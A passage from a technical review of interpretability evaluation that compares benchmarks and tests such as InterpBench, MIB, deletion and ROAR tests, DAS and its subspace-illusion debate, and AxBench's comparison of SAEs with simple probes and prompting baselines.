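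They used the models to compare five ways of finding circuits. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components ($p \approx 0.0004$). An earlier comparison, on a few tasks that included circuits people had worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two.

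Edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies gradient-based attribution patching to connections, performed poorly. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is just as good as ACDC, but a non-significant difference across 16 models can't establish that. They suspect that plain EAP did badly because gradients in their models are very small, possibly because the models were trained until every check reached 100%. Integrated gradients were invented for functions that go flat, so it makes sense that EAP-IG did better. If so, EAP may have failed because of how the test models were trained.

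### Planted evidence for input attributions

InterpBench tests attributions to a network's internal connections. A researcher can run an equivalent test for attributions to the input by planting a shortcut, which means stamping a small mark on some training pictures and making the label depend only on the mark. If covering the mark reduces the trained network's accuracy to chance, the network relies on it, and a correct saliency map should put most of its score there. If the mark covers 4% of the picture, a map that spreads its score evenly gives the mark 4%, so that is the baseline. Yona and Greenfeld came close to this design by adding circles and rectangles to pictures, but they judged the maps by eye.

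A planted mark is also conspicuous, so even an edge detector would highlight it. The test therefore needs a second network trained on the same marks but with labels that don't depend on them. A good method flags the mark in the first network but not in the second. A trojan, a hidden trigger that makes a network give an output chosen by an attacker, allows a harder test, because the network behaves normally until the trigger appears and an investigator may have only inputs without the trigger.

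### MIB and the search for circuits

The main tests in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, use four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, without planting a known mechanism in them. The models are tested on tasks where they are at least 75% accurate, including two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, facts about cities, and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on MIB's private test sets and includes scores for earlier methods.

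In the circuit track, each method ranks a model's connections. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to 50%, and gives everything else its values from a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with different names. With $m$ for the model's preference for the correct answer over the counterfactual one, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

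The first metric, CPR, is the area under $f$ across circuit sizes, and higher is better. The second, CMD, is the area between $f$ and 1, and lower is better. Suppose the full model scores the correct answer 4 points above the incorrect one, and an empty circuit scores them equally. A circuit with a 6-point gap has a faithfulness $f$ of 1.5, which raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.5 in CMD.

Among the earlier methods, EAP and a version of EAP-IG did best overall. On the natural models, the EAP-IG version scored between 0.00 and 0.22 on CMD, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still treated these two as MIB's best attribution methods when testing a replacement for their gradients.

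Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit competition. One team averaged the scores of four methods and had the highest or joint highest CPR on all three combinations of model and task it entered. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign across samples of the data. Its CMD scores were strong in most places, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama it scored 0.45, worse than plain EAP's 0.09. Arad and colleagues say there is no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

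In more recent results, the ranking of two methods depends on the metric. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports that MAttr has a higher CPR than the paper's own method on MIB's public test set, but that most of the lead comes from circuits with a faithfulness above 1. On CMD, the paper's method is ahead. Although the comparison comes from a competitor, it is right that faithfulness above 1 shouldn't count in a method's favor here. A circuit that has a larger margin for the right answer than the full model may be useful for improving performance, but it isn't an accurate account of the model.

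### MIB and the search for variables

The other track comes closer to checking a method against a known answer. The researcher writes the task as a small causal model with named variables, such as a city's country or the carried 1 in an addition. The method must then identify which features of an activation hold a given variable. The benchmark replaces those features with their values from another input and checks whether the output changes as the causal model predicts.

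The table gives the percentage of correct outputs on Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers. DAS uses labelled examples to learn new directions for a variable. The mask also learns from labelled examples, but only chooses among existing features. "Plain neurons" here are the coordinates of the activation.

| Features | City's country | Carried one | Position of the right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from DAS | 58 | 54 | 77 |
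| Mask over plain neurons | 53 | 47 | 66 |
| Mask over SAE latents | 50 | 38 | 58 |
| Mask over principal components | 48 | 37 | 53 |
| Whole activation | 47 | 35 | 46 |

Averaged over layers, SAE latents scored below plain neurons in all 12 combinations of model and variable that include SAEs. If we compare each method's best layer instead, the latents lead in three of the 12, by one point each. Since individual coordinates have no special role, SAEs should have been able to beat neurons. DAS beat the mask over neurons in 13 of 14 combinations.

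The only team to enter this track extended DAS with non-linear functions during training and raised the score for a city's country from 58 to 70. The team's simpler variant did not improve the score for the carried 1 (53 against 54). Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods can potentially find any variable, including one the model doesn't have, much as a flexible probe can memorise labels. They ask for more controls before anyone treats the gains as discoveries about the model.

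Similar doubts apply to DAS. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) re-examined CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, where DAS scored a median of 2.1–3.1 times as high as replacing the whole activation. When replacing part of the activation has a larger effect than replacing all of it, the method may have found an efficient way to change the output rather than the place where the model stores the variable. Once scores on a control task with arbitrary labels were subtracted, DAS was no more selective than replacing the whole activation at seven of nine model sizes. MIB counts correct outputs, so a larger effect doesn't automatically raise the score, but DAS is still trained on the kind of output the benchmark checks.

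*PLOT* (2026) criticizes benchmarks such as MIB for mixing pairs of inputs in which the variable should change with pairs in which it should stay the same. If it should stay the same in 80% of the pairs, a method that changes nothing scores 80%. Reporting scores separately for the two kinds of pair would fix this.

Unsupervised methods have improved since the competition. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) introduces MFA, which describes activations by local regions instead of one set of directions for the whole space. With a learned mask, MFA beat SAEs and principal components by 3–16 points on facts about cities, and beat the mask over neurons in five of six cases. These scores come from MIB's validation data, so they aren't directly comparable with scores on the private test.

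### Is the easy case easy?

Planted mechanisms may be cleaner than learned ones, or just built differently. Gupta and colleagues accept that their models are tiny and that each runs only one algorithm. But they call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that can't find the right circuit in these small models won't give faithful results on a state-of-the-art model either.

That reply works only if the planted case is easier in every way that matters to the method. It may not be for EAP, because gradients in InterpBench models are unusually small. Plain EAP did poorly on those models in the original comparison but came close to the best methods on most of MIB's natural tasks. MIB also includes InterpBench models, and methods rank differently on them than on natural models. A version of EAP that replaces components with their average values scored 0.78 on the InterpBench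 models, ahead of 0.71 for the leading EAP-IG version. On natural models, that EAP-IG version had the better CMD in 10 of 11 cases.

Part of the reversal may come from the scoring, since MIB's natural tests use counterfactual replacements, as EAP-IG does, rather than averages. A good CMD also shows only that a circuit behaves like the model, and the model may use a different circuit. The natural results therefore show that a low rank on InterpBench is a poor reason to discard a method, but they don't prove that EAP was right.

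The failure of three SAE designs on synthetic activations is more informative, because the data matched the assumptions behind SAEs and TopK solved the same problem. A failure is most informative when another method succeeds and the likely cause of the failure would also be present in a real model.

Methods that learn from planted cases can pick up patterns specific to how those cases were made. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trains a network to predict circuits and tests it on InterpBench models that it hasn't seen. The network could still learn patterns from InterpBench's training procedure along with anything general about circuits, and the paper calls for tests on larger, real-world models.

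In a natural model, a low score may mean that the supposed answer is wrong. DAS scores only 54% on the carried one in Llama, so either DAS is failing or Llama adds numbers without a carry variable. Testing DAS on a transformer trained to use a carry variable could help. If DAS finds the variable there but still can't find it in Llama, it becomes more likely that Llama doesn't use one.

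## Testing whether the structure found affects the output

MIB scores methods by replacing part of a model's activations and checking the output. Researchers can test many other findings the same way. If a pixel, a direction or a component matters to a network, changing it should change the network's output. But removing it always means putting something else in its place, and the network may be reacting to the substitute.

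### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion test checks an attribution by replacing a picture's pixels with those of a reference input, starting with the pixels with the highest attribution scores. After each step, the researcher records the network's score for the class it originally chose. If the attribution is right, this class score should fall quickly, so a small area under the class-score curve is good. The insertion test starts from the reference input and adds the picture's pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

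The results of both tests depend on the reference input, even for $f = x_1 + x_2$ at $(3, 2)$. With the reference $(0, 0)$, replacing the first input lowers the output from 5 to 2, and replacing the second lowers it from 5 to 3, so the first input matters more. With the reference $(2.5, 0)$, the same replacements give 4.5 and 3, so the second input matters more. Both answers are correct, because the first input is compared with 0 in one case and with 2.5, which might be its usual value, in the other. Integrated gradients gives $(3, 2)$ from the first reference and $(0.5, 2)$ from the second, so whichever version shares the deletion test's reference has an advantage on that test.

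Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, found this sensitivity in a real image classifier, ResNet50. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, replacing pixels with, for example, noise, a single value, local averages or shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended so much on the replacement that a researcher could choose a replacement to favour a particular method.

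They also proved that the best method changes with the reference in linear models, so the complexity of deep networks can't be the only cause. If a removed pixel is set to zero, the output loses $w_i x_i$, and gradient times input and integrated gradients rank the pixels best. If the test adds random noise to the pixel instead, the expected size of the change depends only on the weight $w_i$, and the plain gradient is best. For example, with weights $(1, 3)$ and pixels $(4, 1)$, setting the first pixel to zero changes the output more than setting the second to zero (4 against 3), but adding noise to the second changes the output three times as much on average as adding it to the first.

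Insertion gave a much more stable ranking, but probably for a bad reason. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered picture was by how far its activation near the end of the network was from that of the nearest ordinary image. About 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far outside the normal range, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. Regardless of the reference, insertion may favour methods that quickly make a strange picture look normal.

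No standard reference removed information well while keeping pictures normal. For most of them, the network confidently predicted some class even when the reference filled the whole picture. Filling gaps with a generative model doesn't solve the problem, because the model may put the deleted evidence back. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model may replace the deleted snow with more snow.

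Picard and colleagues instead generated one reference image per network, optimised so that the activations entering the last layer are close to zero. This image achieved a better balance than the other references. However, they measured how much information an image removed by how far the network's output scores fell, and an image optimised in this way does well on that measure almost by construction.

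### Retraining after the removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduce a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). It computes an attribution for every training and test image and replaces the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, so that such images are not unfamiliar to the network when it is tested. A better attribution should make the new network's accuracy fall further. They trained five networks for each setting because accuracy varies between training runs.

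Retraining makes a large difference to the results of a deletion test. ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the unfamiliar pictures rather than lost information. Someone who ran only the deletion test could have concluded that the random pixels were vital.

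Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on synthetic data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. They removed the uninformative inputs first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quite quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed and only the informative ones were left to remove.

On three photograph datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better. But ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the estimates, did worse than a single estimate, so how the estimates are combined matters more than the extra computation.

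ROAR's main weakness is that it tests a different network from the one the attribution explains. In the two-value network from earlier, where the output depends only on $a$ but $b$ agrees with $a$ 90% of the time, an attribution correctly gives all the credit to $a$. If we remove $a$ and retrain, the new network can use $b$ and still be right 90% of the time. If $b$ always equalled $a$, the retrained network would lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and remove pixels in stages, so that a sudden drop in accuracy can show when the last copy of some information is gone. This helps detect redundancy but doesn't show which copy the original network used.

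*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If an attribution picks out exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole, which may be enough to classify the picture. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. One plausible reason is that a blurry map removes pixels in solid patches, while a grainy one leaves neighbouring pixels from which a network can guess the missing ones. ROAR is therefore better evidence about where the images carry information on the label than about which pixels the original network used.

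### Erasing a probed property

Removal tests work on activations as well as pixels. Amnesic probing, a method from 2021, starts with a linear probe that can read some property from the activations, such as part of speech. It then removes the direction $w$ that the probe uses:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w.$$

The researcher removes the direction a linear probe uses to predict a property, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no linear probe can predict the property better than chance. If the network then does worse at its usual task, it may have been using the property. Méloux and colleagues list this method among attempts to reduce false discoveries in probing.

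In the two-value network with independent values, the probe for $b$ uses the direction $(0, 1)$. Removing it leaves $(a, 0)$, and the output $2a$ doesn't change, which correctly shows that the network ignores $b$. But if $a$ and $b$ agree 90% of the time, a second probe can still predict $b$ from $a$ with 90% accuracy. The procedure then removes $a$ as well, and the output becomes zero for every input. This doesn't show that the network uses $b$, because the erasure also removed $a$, which is correlated with $b$. Removing two random directions would have the same effect, since the activation has only two dimensions.

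The choice of substitute value matters inside the network too. Suppose one coordinate is close to 10 on every input, and later layers rely on that. Setting it to zero could ruin the output, while replacing it with its average would barely change it. The damage from setting it to zero would show that the network depends on the coordinate being near 10, but not that the coordinate carries any information about the input.

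### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another real input, rather than with an artificial value. The patch is called an interchange intervention when the researcher compares the result with the prediction of a written algorithm, as in MIB's track on variables.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a network receives four vectors and must output "true" if $(x_1 = x_2)$ and $(x_3 = x_4)$ have the same truth value, and "false" otherwise. One possible algorithm first checks whether the left pair is equal and stores the answer in a variable $z$. For an input where both pairs are equal, this algorithm outputs "true", but it outputs "false" if we replace $z$ with its value from a second input where the left pair differs. If the network stores $z$ in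 some part of its activation, replacing that part with its value from the second input should also change the network's output for the first input to "false".

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which scored highest among MIB's established methods for finding variables, searches for that part. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and the number $k$ of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
2. Rotate the activation with an orthogonal matrix $W$, which changes the axes but preserves all lengths and angles.
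3. Replace the first $k$ rotated coordinates with those from the second input, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust $W$ by gradient descent so that the output matches the algorithm's prediction, while keeping the network's weights fixed.
5. Repeat over many pairs of inputs, then measure the accuracy on pairs that took no part in the search.

For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

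$$\tilde h = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v,$$

where $h$ comes from the first input and $h'$ from the second. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs $(x_n, x'_n)$ for which the patched network gives the output that the algorithm $A$ predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_y\, p\big(y \mid x_n, do(h := \tilde h_n)\big) = A\big(x_n, do(z := z(x'_n))\big)\Big].$$

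The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. A score of 100% means that the algorithm describes the network correctly under the interventions the researcher tried. Whether a score is low depends on the pairs. Guessing gives 50% on the equality task, but if the patch should change the answer for every pair, a patch that does nothing scores 0%.

### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a patch can have exactly the predicted effect along a direction that the network doesn't use. In its example, a network's activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is twice the second entry plus the third, which always equals $x$. The signal passes through the third entry. The first entry doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

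Suppose we patch from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$:

| What we patch | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| First entry | $(5, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| Second entry | $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| Third entry | $(1, 0, 5)$ | 5 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(3, 2, 1)$ | 5 |

Patching the first or second entry alone does not change the output, but patching along their sum changes it to 5, just as patching the third entry does. The two activations differ by 4 in the first entry and 0 in the second, and the patch splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each entry. The 2 added to the first entry has no effect, but the 2 added to the second adds 4 to the output. The first entry therefore determines the size of the change, which affects the output only through the second entry, which is normally dormant.

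Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task about Mary and John. Earlier work had shown that attention heads in two layers pass on whether the right name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to play no significant part. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for a direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much each patch reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names, and how often the model switched to the wrong name.

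| What they patched | Reduction in the gap (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |

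The MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 dimensions and its output has 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation have no effect on the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP direction that lies in those dimensions, most of the effect of patching it disappeared. Patching the whole MLP did not change the model's output in the intended way. Patching the direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect when they removed the part that does not affect the name-copying heads.

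Patching the residual-stream direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, which raises the same doubt as the DAS results on CausalGym. But Makelov and colleagues also computed, without DAS, the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the name-copying heads. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This agreement between two methods is better evidence than a high patching score alone.

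Makelov and colleagues expect similar false directions in many MLPs that lie between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal, so some direction inside it will vary with the signal even if the MLP's output ignores that direction. Another direction inside it will be able to affect the output, and DAS can combine the two. This may also explain why researchers can make a model "believe" that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by changing the weights of one MLP, even in a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such edits are nearly equivalent to interventions along a single direction, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

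### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, dispute that this is an illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* argues that the test for an illusion also rejects the direction everyone agrees is right. In the small network, the right direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. Since the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, only the part of a direction along $(0, 2, 1)$ can affect it. For the right direction, that part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, producing only a fifth of the original change, so the test would classify the right direction as illusory.

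This objection is correct, but it depends on the scaling. The vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is shorter than 1, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. If we rescale the vector, the patched output is 5, and the right direction passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the direct calculation gives no discrepancy. However, the false direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ then passes too, because its effective part also lies along $(0, 2, 1)$. Without rescaling, the false direction gives 2.6, so it keeps more of its effect than the right one. With or without rescaling, the test does not single out the false direction in this small network.

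Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial there. Rotating the axes of the activation can give the supposedly false direction the role of the third entry. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the calculation $x - x + x$, which copies its input in two equally good ways. In GPT-2, the same rotation would have to mix the MLP's activation with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the architecture. The argument for GPT-2 therefore relies on treating those parts as meaningful units.

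Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They repeated the search and got about the same accuracies, 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, but they interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. They add that the gap between logits can shrink by half without any change in behaviour. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 reduces the gap by about 50%. But the average gap here was much larger, about 3.5, which means odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. A reduction of 46.7% lowers those odds to roughly 6 to 1, and a few more components with the same effect would change the answer. Still, an accuracy of 4% would not have led anyone to claim that the MLP stores the position of the name.

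Wu and colleagues have a stronger point about the experiment on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model give one particular answer, so Wu and colleagues would not accept it as an explanation. The experiment on names doesn't have this flaw, because its test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences.

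Both sides accept that patching along the MLP direction changes the model's output, but they disagree about what that means. One possibility is that the MLP contains two signals about the names that normally cancel out, and the patch changes only one. Wu and colleagues would regard this as an interesting discovery about the model. Makelov and colleagues think it more likely that the MLP plays no part in the task and that the patch creates a new path through it. Their best evidence is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Training can't have put a meaningful signal into a random MLP, so finding a direction that works is no evidence that training put one into the real MLP, although this doesn't prove that the real MLP contains none.

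### Flexible maps can fit a random network

DAS assumes that a variable lies along straight directions. If a model represents the variable in some other way, a linear search may miss it, so it is tempting to replace the rotation with something more flexible. But Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, one can align any algorithm that solves a task with any network that solves it. A perfect score then says nothing about which algorithm the network follows. Their theorem needs five assumptions:

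- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Because different inputs have different activations, a flexible enough map can identify each input from its activation and assign it the correct value of any variable. Every output is reachable, so the map can also convert a changed value back into an activation that produces the desired answer. The map then computes the algorithm, and the network only has to keep the inputs distinct and turn the resulting activation into an output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. They also note that the third assumption can fail in theory, though it seems to hold in practice.

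The theorem doesn't cover random networks, because they don't solve the task, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. On the equality task, a flexible map reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. On indirect object identification, it reached 100% on untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models don't learn the task in training. The largest begins to learn it around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start of training.

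The accuracy of linear maps depended more on what the model had learned. On the largest model, it rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task and came close to 100% only after full training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to believe that the model represents the variable linearly, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so in those cases the map must have contributed something the model can't do alone.

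The choice of map can also change which layer seems to store a variable. In a small network, the equality variables seemed much harder to find in the third layer than in the first when the maps were linear, but the difference disappeared with flexible maps. The linear result could still be right, since the flexible map might have computed the variables itself. But because the result depends on the map, "layer 1 stores the variable" is a claim about what a linear map can find there.

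One further experiment points to a way of testing whether flexible maps are useful despite the results on random networks. When the training and test sentences shared no names, the flexible map had low accuracy on indirect object identification. It had learned something that worked for new sentences with familiar names, but not a general rule for the position of a name. The non-linear version of DAS entered in the MIB competition would be more convincing if it passed this kind of test and failed on a random network.

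### When a removal changes nothing

A patch or ablation that has no effect can also mislead, because another component may do the same job. Suppose two components each detect that a review is negative, and the output depends on whether at least one of them is active. An investigator who removed them one at a time would see no change and conclude that neither matters, even though removing both changes the answer.

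A component may also become active only after another is ablated. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that found a "hydra effect", in which ablating seemingly important components did not change a language model's behaviour because other pathways took over. GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification has "backup" heads that can copy names much as the main heads do.

Suppose a head normally adds 4 to the score of the right name. A later backup head normally adds nothing, but adds 3 if the first head is missing. Ablating the first head then lowers the score by only 1. If we hold the backup at its usual value of 0 during the ablation, the score falls by the full 4. The drop of 1 is the effect of deleting the head from the model, and the drop of 4 is what the head contributes when the model runs normally.

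Testing components one at a time can also miss information that is spread across many of them. Wu and colleagues searched for the position of the name in each attention head of GPT-2's layer 8 separately, and every head scored 0% accuracy. Yet a direction across the output of the whole attention module scored about 48%. The two heads that earlier work had identified as the most important scored less than 20% together. Accuracy counts only changes large enough to switch the answer, so a head that moves the odds from 33:1 to 10:1 still scores zero. Researchers should therefore report the change in logits as well as the accuracy, and test groups of components before calling any one irrelevant.

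### Making an intervention informative

A large enough disturbance will change almost any output, so researchers need to compare an intervention with random ones that change the activation by the same amount. If two activations of 768 dimensions differ by a vector of length 10, they typically differ by only about 0.36 along a random direction. Patching along that direction does almost nothing, so nearly any direction with a real effect will beat this control. A fairer control adds a random vector with the same length as the change the real patch makes. Lens directions and random ones nearly tied on Gemma-2-9b, which shows how much such a control can matter.

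Even that comparison is too weak a test of DAS, because DAS searches for a direction with a large effect. A better control is to repeat the whole search on a random network or with arbitrary labels for the variable.

The researcher should also measure outputs that the intervention is supposed to leave unchanged, as the RAVEL benchmark does and as the questions about Germany did for the Jacobian lens. It helps to choose these outputs before running the experiment, because a researcher who chooses them afterward can always find some that stayed the same.

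Held-out inputs need to differ from the training inputs in whatever the search could have memorised. Testing on new sentences with the same names was not enough to reveal that the flexible maps had overfit. Makelov and colleagues also found that ordinary DAS overfits when its training data contain only a few names.

A final useful check is whether the patched activations still look like those the model normally produces. Picard and colleagues' measure for altered pictures, the distance to the nearest ordinary example, would also work for patched activations. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues looked at how much the MLP's output contributed to the direction that the name-copying heads read. This contribution hardly depended on the order of the names before the patch, but afterwards it depended on the order strongly and in the opposite direction, so the patch had made the MLP do something it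 doesn't normally do.

An unusual activation isn't enough to reject an intervention, though. In the network with the activation $(x, 0, x)$, the false patch gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and the correct patch gives $(1, 0, 5)$. No input produces either one, because the first and third entries are always equal. To find out which of those entries affects the output, a researcher has to give them different values, and any patch that does so will take the network outside its normal range.

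## Comparing the method with simple probes and prompts

Even if a patch shows that a direction affects a model's output, a far simpler method may be just as useful. An SAE latent that flags toxic comments is of little use if a logistic regression that trains in seconds flags them better. Researchers have run many such comparisons on SAEs, and the results helped persuade Google DeepMind's interpretability team to pause its basic research on them.

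### A baseline for each kind of claim

For a claim about detection, the standard baselines are logistic regression on the activations and difference of means. Difference of means takes the direction between two group averages, as in the steering example with $a$ and $b$, and scores a new activation by how far it lies along that direction. Flexible probes are also fair baselines, even those that would fail a control task, because the comparison is only about which method detects the property best.

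The simplest baseline for steering is to prompt the model to behave in the desired way. Another is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on examples of the behaviour. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, trains only a small addition to the weights.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with these baselines on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer tested, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents. The training data for each concept were 72 responses that a language model wrote to include the concept and 72 ordinary responses. In the detection task, each method scores new passages, some of which use a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, the model answers everyday instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for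 inclusion of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives 0.

The table shows averages over two layers of each model. The detection score is AUROC, the ranking measure used with InterpBench, so random guessing would score about 0.5. ReFT-r1 is the team's own method, which learns one direction for both tasks.

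| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent whose description named the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |

The linear probe is one of the best detectors but one of the worst methods for steering, so it is a weak baseline for steering when used alone. This may be because the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activation. Suppose an activation is $(c + n, n)$, where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and $n$ is noise that affects both coordinates. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But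 the concept changes only the first coordinate, and difference of means finds that direction, $(1, 0)$. Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second coordinate, which the concept does not affect.

For a claim that a pixel, token or component is important, the baseline is gradient attribution, or activation patching if there are few enough components to patch one by one. AxBench tested two gradient methods as concept detectors, and they scored 0.43 and 0.25, worse than guessing. Beating them at that task therefore wouldn't show that a new method detects concepts well, even though gradient methods were among the strongest at finding circuits in MIB.

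If a technique is meant to explain something, such as why a model treats two groups of prompts differently, the baseline is to read the prompts and answers or have a language model read them. An investigator who sees only transcripts is one form of this baseline.

### Equal labels, information and effort

AxBench also shows that an SAE's detection score can depend heavily on labels. Using the latent whose published description named the concept, the SAE trailed difference of means by 0.247. Using a latent chosen with the same 144 labelled examples, it trailed by only 0.025. The choice of latent therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the gap, and Wu and colleagues partly blame poor descriptions for the low scores. But an SAE that needs labels to find the right latent loses its main advantage over a probe. Choosing the latent with labels didn't improve steering, where the score fell slightly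 from 0.165 to 0.157.

Counting words did almost as well at detection as the best SAE latent, without using the network. The language model had written the positive examples to include the concept, so the vocabulary was often enough to identify them. The detection scores are a good test of whether a method works, but they are weak evidence about whether the task requires the network's internals.

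A fair comparison also requires giving each method access to the same part of the input. An earlier study at Anthropic found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. The SAE probes used each latent's highest value across the prompt, and the baseline used the highest value of each raw coordinate, which makes it weak because individual coordinates have no special role. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, measured how much access to the input matters. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole prompt but the baselines could use only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole prompt, through a probe that learns which tokens to weight most.

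The new method and the simple ones should be tuned equally thoroughly. For steering, the most important setting is strength, since a push that is too weak does nothing and one that is too strong ruins the text. AxBench tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and scored it on five others. The vectors should also have the same length, or the same strength setting will push by a different amount for each method. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) and *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) both rescale every vector to length 1, whichever method produced it.

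Matching the methods on compute is harder, because an SAE takes much more compute to train than a probe but can then be used for any number of concepts, while each probe covers only one. In AxBench, labelled examples cost less than $0.00006 each to generate, so a set of 144 costs under a cent. Sets for 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140, not counting the compute to run the model on them. At these prices, it is hard to justify an SAE as a way to save money on labelling concepts that people can already name.

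### Adding SAE probes to a pool

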